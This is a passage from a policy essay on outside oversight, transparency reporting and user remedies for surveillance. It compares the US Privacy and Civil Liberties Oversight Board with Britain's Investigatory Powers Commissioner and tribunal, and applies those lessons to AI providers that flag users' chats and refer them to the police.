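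A judge could limit the damage by asking the provider how many accounts match before the police see any names. The judge could then release the names if only two accounts matched and other evidence showed that the suspect had typed the prompt, but refuse if 10,000 matched. EFF also wants providers to promise to fight bulk demands in court and to publish how many they receive. OpenAI's figures don't list bulk demands separately.

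### Companies as a check on the state

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) that big technology companies have become an important check on government surveillance. The government depends on them for data, and they have commercial and ideological reasons to resist. Rozenshtein describes how they insist on formal legal orders and challenge some of them in court, design products that make surveillance harder, and lobby for tighter laws. Their resistance also helps courts and Congress, which might otherwise never hear about a dispute.

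Some good evidence supports this view. Yahoo fought its surveillance orders in court, and Apple refused in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a terrorist's iPhone. OpenAI similarly insists on a warrant for chats.

But companies have often cooperated when they had less reason to resist. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK cooperated for decades. In August 2013 the FISA court noted that no phone company had ever challenged an order under the phone-records program. AI providers may fall somewhere in between, because they need users' trust but also want government contracts and have to worry about regulation.

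Rozenshtein's account also fits compelled disclosure much better than referrals. A company can resist a demand, but when it reports its own user, it starts the disclosure itself, and no one else is there to object. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge have increased the financial risk of not reporting, so providers may now have a commercial interest in giving the police more.

Rozenshtein recognizes a democratic problem too. When a company designs a product that police can't search even with a valid warrant, it makes a decision that voters and courts might have made differently. A company that sets its own threshold for calling the police has similar power. In both cases, executives make a public decision and can change it without asking anyone.

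## Outside overseers, public reporting and remedies

Someone outside a company should be able to examine its executives' decisions about which users to report to the police. For US intelligence, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) does some of this outside review. It can read classified files and question officials, but its advice is not binding.

### Testing whether a program works

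Congress gave the board its present form in 2007. The president fills its five seats with the Senate's approval, and no party may hold more than three of them. The board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012. Its chairman took office a week before The Guardian published the first story based on Snowden's documents, on 5 June 2013.

PCLOB's members had already chosen Section 702 as a priority, but they began studying the phone-records program only after the leak, when senators and President Obama asked them to. According to the board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), they received classified briefings, watched the NSA demonstrate the system, read secret court opinions and held two public meetings. They let the intelligence agencies correct facts in draft passages about the program's effectiveness, but left their conclusions out of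 those drafts.

The government had credited its surveillance programs with 54 counterterrorism successes, and the phone records had played a part in 12 of them. The board found that the records had mostly given the FBI extra leads on suspects it already knew about, or reassurance that a foreign plot had no American connection. It therefore found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. By three votes to two, the board concluded that the law did not authorize the program and that the government should end it.

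The two dissenters thought the program was lawful, and that it was wrong to judge it only by the attacks it had already helped to stop. They had a point, because a program that helps only rarely can go years without a success. If a program were decisive once every ten years on average, the chance of no success in seven years would be about 50% (e^(−0.7)). If it were decisive once a year on average, that chance would be less than one in a thousand. The board's finding is therefore strong evidence that the program didn't regularly stop attacks, but weak evidence that it wouldn't help once in a long while. The majority didn't think that possibility justified keeping records of nearly everyone's calls.

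PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), published six months later, was much more favorable. Hunton's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA’s Non-U.S. Surveillance Program Lawful* quotes its finding that the program's information had been "valuable and effective in protecting the nation's security". The board found no evidence of intentional abuse, but it was uneasy about how many Americans' messages the program might collect and about searches for those messages. The same five people reached nearly opposite conclusions about the value of two programs in the same year, which makes both findings easier to believe.

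The members later disagreed about Section 702 as well. In 2023, three of the five wanted searches for information about Americans to require the FISA court's approval, and the other two published their objections.

AI monitoring has had no comparable test. OpenAI's claim that its referrals disrupt violent plots rests on links to two news reports, as Rijo points out. An outside board would ask to see all of the roughly 200 referrals from that quarter, not two the company had picked. It would ask whether each case involved real danger and whether the police would have learned of it anyway. A few years of records could probably show whether referrals help with stalking or threats against a partner, but they would be much less useful for judging the effect on mass shootings, which are too rare.

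### How the board lost its quorum

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, the White House told Democratic members of the board to resign within two days or lose their jobs. The removals left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, but the board needs three to conduct oversight business.

Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused to resign, were fired, and sued. Judge Walton, who had restricted the phone-records program in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that the firings were illegal. He wrote that if the president could fire members at will, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

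An appeals court put that ruling on hold in July. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) gives two main reasons why the government was likely to win. First, the board's statute doesn't limit the president's power to remove members. Second, the Supreme Court has sometimes inferred such a limit for bodies that decide cases, but this board only analyzes and advises, so its lack of power to decide cases counted against its independence.

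The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. The Supreme Court ruled for the president in 2026. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* summarizes the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. That leaves LeBlanc and Felten with a weak case. Their case was apparently still undecided on 13 November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with them. Four days later, an appeals panel heard arguments about removals from two small government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). One was probably LeBlanc and Felten's board.

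A court victory for LeBlanc and Felten would no longer restore the board's quorum. Felten could have stayed only until January 2026, according to Walton's order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* reproduces. LeBlanc's term runs to 2028, so only LeBlanc could return, and the board would have two members.

The staff still publish reports under a policy that the full board adopted in October 2024. One came out in April 2026, while Congress was debating whether to renew Section 702. It concluded that the program remained very valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. It also warned that the FBI could miss threats because it was reluctant to search the program's data for information about Americans. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*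 (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology calling it "a BethCLOB report". Williams had also published an op-ed urging Congress to renew the law.

The report's findings may well be right. The Justice Department's inspector general had also found better compliance, and had heard officials worry about excessive caution. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page also lists a staff report that criticized how the FBI sets priorities on domestic terrorism, so the office still publishes criticism. But readers could compare the majority's reasoning with the dissent in 2014 and 2023, while in 2026 there was nobody on the board to write a dissent.

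The board was already fragile before 2025. It shrank to one member in 2017, and The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that it had missed its own deadline for a public report on Executive Order 12333. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* notes that only one member had ever served a full six years. At the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, one of whom it identified as a technologist, and its budget that year was $12.3 million. The Just Security article still recommends the board as a model for overseeing the government's own use of AI, but with full-time members and far more technical staff.

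### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain gives its main overseer more power and makes removal much harder.

| | US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Approves surveillance in advance | No | Yes, with the other judicial commissioners |
| Whom it oversees | Federal agencies' counterterrorism work | Intelligence agencies, police and hundreds of other public bodies |
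| Who serves | Five members, four of them part-time | Serving or retired senior judges, about 15 in all |
| Staff | 25 in 2023 | About 50 |
| Who can remove members | The president, as the courts now read the law | Normally only both Houses of Parliament, by a vote |

The commissioner's inspectors visit agencies regularly and check their records, and agencies must report their own errors. The commissioner must tell anyone who has been seriously harmed by an error if doing so is in the public interest, but the US board has no such duty.

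The British commissioner is not fully independent either. The prime minister appoints the commissioner on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister. Terms last only three years, though they are renewable. The office also gets its money and staff through the Home Office, whose minister issues many of the warrants the commissioners review. The prime minister can also leave sensitive passages out of the commissioner's annual report.

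The job also contains a conflict, because the same office approves warrants and later inspects how agencies used them. An inspector who finds a serious problem may be finding fault with a colleague's decision. The American system avoids this by separating the two roles. Despite having strong powers, the commissioner didn't discover MI5's data-handling failures until MI5 reported them.

The British rule on removing overseers is probably the most useful thing to copy for an AI provider's overseer. A company could give outside reviewers fixed terms and put their budget in a trust, so that it couldn't fire them after a critical report. The American board is the better model for what reviewers should ask, because it examined whether a whole program was worth having, which a judge who approves one warrant at a time can seldom do.

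### What secret programs disclose

The phone-records program shows how little official statistics can reveal. Before 2013, the Justice Department sent Congress a short public letter each year with the number of FISA applications. The letter for 2012 listed 212 applications for business records. The phone-records orders came up for renewal about every 90 days, so only a handful of the 212 would have concerned the program. Nobody could have guessed from the total that those few covered nearly every American with a phone.

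Some members of Congress knew about the program but could not discuss it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". The Guardian's story came out less than three months later.

The FISA court repeatedly approved the program in secret for seven years from 2006, accepting the government's legal argument for it. PCLOB later observed that the argument came under wider scrutiny once people knew about it. The board rejected the argument in January 2014, a federal appeals court rejected it in May 2015, and Congress ended the program the following month, two years after it became public.

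Leaks are a poor way to oversee surveillance, because they can expose legitimate operations too, and the leaker decides what the public learns. The government now publishes more itself. The intelligence director's office reports yearly figures for targets, searches and unmasking, and a 2015 law requires the government to review significant FISA court opinions for release. Much of what outsiders know about FBI searches comes from those opinions.

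Congress has since set a 180-day deadline for releasing rulings, but the government missed it for the ruling of 17 March 2026, which was due by 13 September. According to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026), EPIC requested the ruling on 7 October, and a week later the intelligence director's office agreed to handle the request quickly. The office then ignored two emails asking for an update, and EPIC sued on 24 November. Congress was deciding whether to renew the law during those weeks, so even a short delay could keep the ruling out of the debate. A deadline is much less useful when the only way to enforce it is a lawsuit that may outlast the debate.

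### What a company report should contain

AI providers' reports have some of the weaknesses of the old Justice Department letters. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives the number of accounts affected as well as the number of requests. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over content from 84 accounts and other data from 307. But these figures cover only government requests, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no entry for the company's own referrals to the police over violence.

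OpenAI publishes a separate report required by European law, and its figures depend heavily on definitions. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports no orders from EU governments under the relevant article of that law in 2025, while OpenAI's worldwide report lists 309 government requests in the second half of the year. Both can be accurate, because European police may have made requests under other laws, but someone who read only the EU report would get the wrong idea of how often governments make requests. OpenAI also counts warnings to users as suspensions, so the suspension total doesn't show how many people lost access.

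OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report could be a real improvement. The company plans to publish it every six months, with the first report, in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised anonymized examples, changes in policy, and data on how well its safeguards work. But Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of bans, and that it will decide which findings are "meaningful". The figure of 200 referrals came without a count of the cases staff had escalated, so readers can't tell how selective staff were. They would have referred half the cases if they had escalated 400, but fewer than one in fifty if they had escalated 11,000, as in the earlier illustrative example.

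A useful report would need at least these figures:

| Figure for each six months | What readers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Accounts scanned and accounts flagged, for each type of misuse | How widely each detection rule reaches |
| People whose chats staff read, and how many of them staff cleared | How many harmless users lose some privacy for each real case |
| Bans, appeals and successful appeals | A minimum number of wrongful bans |
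| Referrals by country and type of threat, and what the police found | Whether referrals lead police to real danger |
| Known attackers whom the provider had missed, or had flagged but not referred | How the system fails in the other direction |
| Government demands by legal basis, with bulk demands listed separately | Whether police are asking about suspects or about crowds |
| Cases in which staff broke the rules on opening chats | Whether internal limits work |
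| Dates on which definitions or thresholds changed | Whether a rise comes from users or from new rules |

Anthropic already publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. These figures can be hard to interpret, because a low success rate for appeals could mean that bans are accurate, that reviewers rarely change their minds, or that people who lost an account unfairly didn't appeal.

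The police findings would be the hardest to obtain, since officers often don't tell a company what they found. But with a couple of hundred referrals a quarter, staff could ask about every one and publish the number that got no answer. A provider worried about helping criminals could fairly withhold the score that triggers a flag, but criminals would learn almost nothing useful from the number of flags. In small countries, a total of one or two could point to a particular person, so the provider could combine the totals for several countries.

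The same company would still write the report and choose the definitions. Intelligence agencies also compile their own statistics, and the FBI's count of searches omitted those made with its filter tools until Justice Department lawyers objected. An outside auditor should therefore check the underlying records and sign the figures.

### Suing over secret surveillance

Reports help the public judge a program, but they do little for someone the program has harmed. That person has to find out about the harm before seeking a remedy. US courts hear a claim only from someone who can show a concrete injury, which is very hard to do when the surveillance is secret.

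In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They regularly spoke with people abroad who seemed likely targets, and some had paid to travel to meet them in person instead of phoning. The Supreme Court rejected the case five to four. It reasoned that the plaintiffs would be harmed only if the government targeted their contacts, used Section 702 rather than another power, got the FISA court's approval, succeeded in collecting the messages, and picked up the plaintiffs' own messages among them. The majority called this speculation. It also held that people can't create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen.

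The Solicitor General had assured the Court, on the government's behalf, that other people could challenge the law because prosecutors would have to tell defendants when they used evidence from Section 702. But the Justice Department had not been telling defendants when its evidence was only derived from such surveillance. The Solicitor General learned of this afterwards and pressed for a change. The first defendant got a notice in October 2013, five years after the law passed.

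The ACLU's challenge to the collection of phone records got further, but only because of Snowden. One of the documents he leaked was an order to a Verizon company that served the ACLU, so the ACLU could prove that the NSA had its records. This allowed the appeals court to rule on the program in 2015.

Even people with good evidence can lose if the government persuades a judge that the case would reveal state secrets. TechFreedom's *SCOTUS Should Curb Use of State Secrets Privilege in Surveillance Lawsuits* describes a brief arguing that the other ways to challenge FISA surveillance are illusory, so blocking civil suits leaves almost no recourse. Defendants' experience supports much of that claim.

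### Complaints without proof

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal lets people complain if they can show that spying might have affected them, even if they can't prove that it did. The tribunal can demand secret files, examine them in private with the help of its own lawyer, and order an agency to destroy data or pay compensation.

The US Supreme Court turned away Amnesty's American branch. Two years later, the tribunal told Amnesty's London organization that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had kept some of the organization's messages for longer than the rules allowed, which Amnesty could never have shown for itself. The tribunal had first named an Egyptian group by mistake, and corrected this nine days later.

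The tribunal seldom rules for the people who complain. When it finds nothing unlawful, it usually says only that it has made no decision in their favor, so they don't learn whether the agency spied on them lawfully or not at all. This protects real investigations, but it also means people must trust a body whose reasoning they can't see.

The United States created something similar for foreigners in 2022. People in qualifying countries, including every EU member, can complain through their national privacy regulator. An official in the US intelligence director's office investigates, and the complainant can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the case. Three judges from outside the government hear it, and a special advocate presents the complainant's side. Complainants don't need to prove that they were surveilled. Every complainant receives the same final statement, that the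 review either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

Despite its name, this court is part of the executive branch. The Attorney General appoints its judges and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct, but a president could revoke the order on which the court rests. Americans can't use it, so in this one respect someone in France has an easier way to complain about US surveillance than an American does.

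The European Commission relied on this court when it decided in 2023 that companies could send Europeans' data to the United States. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the decision, arguing that the court was not independent. The EU's General Court ruled against him in September 2025. It held that the safeguards on appointing and removing judges were adequate, and also gave weight to oversight by PCLOB. It judged the arrangement as it stood in 2023, so the firings of January 2025 did not affect the result. Latombe appealed to the EU's highest court that October.

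The firings still matter because the 2022 order called for PCLOB to review the complaints process every year, and the Commission is supposed to withdraw its approval if protection gets worse. A coalition of US groups warned in a letter posted by the Brennan Center (2025) that weakening the board made the data agreement more likely to fail in European courts. Williams met the responsible EU commissioner in July 2026 to discuss the board's continuing role.

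### What a banned or reported user can find out

A user banned from an AI service at least knows about the ban. In the United States, the user's options for challenging it depend mostly on the company's terms. OpenAI allows appeals, but no general federal law requires a provider to explain a ban or allow outside review.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users more, though the law's authors wrote it mainly with websites and social networks in mind. How much of it covers a chatbot depends on what kind of service the chatbot is:

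- **A hosting service** stores information that users provide. It must give reasons when it suspends or closes an account over what the user wrote, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, and whether software made the decision. ChatGPT stores users' chats, so this duty probably covers it.
- **An online platform** also spreads users' information to the public. Its users get at least six months to make a free complaint, which software alone may not decide. They can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions don't bind the company. A custom chatbot that someone publishes in OpenAI's catalog fits this definition fairly well, but a private conversation doesn't.

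OpenAI lists ChatGPT among the services its EU report covers and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the complaints procedure, but it doesn't say there which ones. Someone who loses an account because of private chats therefore has a good claim to reasons but a weaker one to outside review. EU privacy law may also help, because it lets people request a copy of their personal data, which seems to include a safety score, and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

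The Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the police promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but doesn't require it to tell the user about the report. US law mostly leaves the decision to report to the company. In most places, then, a person whom a provider has reported will find out only if the police contact them or prosecutors bring charges. If the police investigate quietly and find nothing, the person may never know that officers have their chats on file.

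The European Court of Human Rights has suggested a sensible minimum for secret surveillance. A state can notify people afterwards so that they can go to court, or it can let them complain to an independent body without proof that they were watched. Users whom an AI provider reports to the police generally have neither safeguard.

### Delayed notice

The usual objection to notifying people is that it warns offenders. Someone who learns that the police have their chats could destroy evidence, flee, or attack sooner. A fraud ring could alert its other members. People might also use notices to work out what the detection system catches, by sending different messages from many accounts and seeing which ones lead to a notice.

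These are strong reasons not to notify someone during an investigation, but they are much weaker once it has ended, and they hardly apply to bans, since a banned user already knows that something triggered the system. Delaying notice also removes most of its value to someone testing the detector. A scammer who changes the wording every few hours gains little from learning what a classifier flagged three months ago.

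US wiretap law has used this compromise since 1968. In an ordinary criminal case, the people named in a wiretap order must normally get a notice within 90 days after the wiretap ends, though a judge can postpone it for good cause. A provider that refers a user to the police could likewise notify the user after 90 days, unless the police asked for more time and an independent reviewer agreed. If the notice went out only when the police said they had finished, many users would never get one because their cases would formally stay open.

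Some exceptions would need to be permanent, or close to it. If a provider reported a man for threatening his former partner, he might blame her for the police visit. A notice could also reach the wrong person, such as an abuser who shares an account with the victim. The reviewer should be able to withhold the notice in such cases, and the user could still complain to an independent body that would check the file.

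Sending users a message about every flag would be a mistake. In the illustrative example, about a million harmless users had their chats flagged and read, and emailing them all would frighten many people over flags a reviewer had already dismissed. For dismissed flags, an entry in an access log that users can open when they like seems enough. The roughly 10,000 harmless users whose cases went further should get a direct notice once the case has closed.

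A notice to a user about a referral should include the date, the agency that received the chats, and a copy of what the provider sent. The copy matters most because the user is often the only person who can explain, for example, that threats in the chats came from a novel. If the explanation proves correct, the provider should restore the account, remove the flag, and send a correction to every agency that received the chats.
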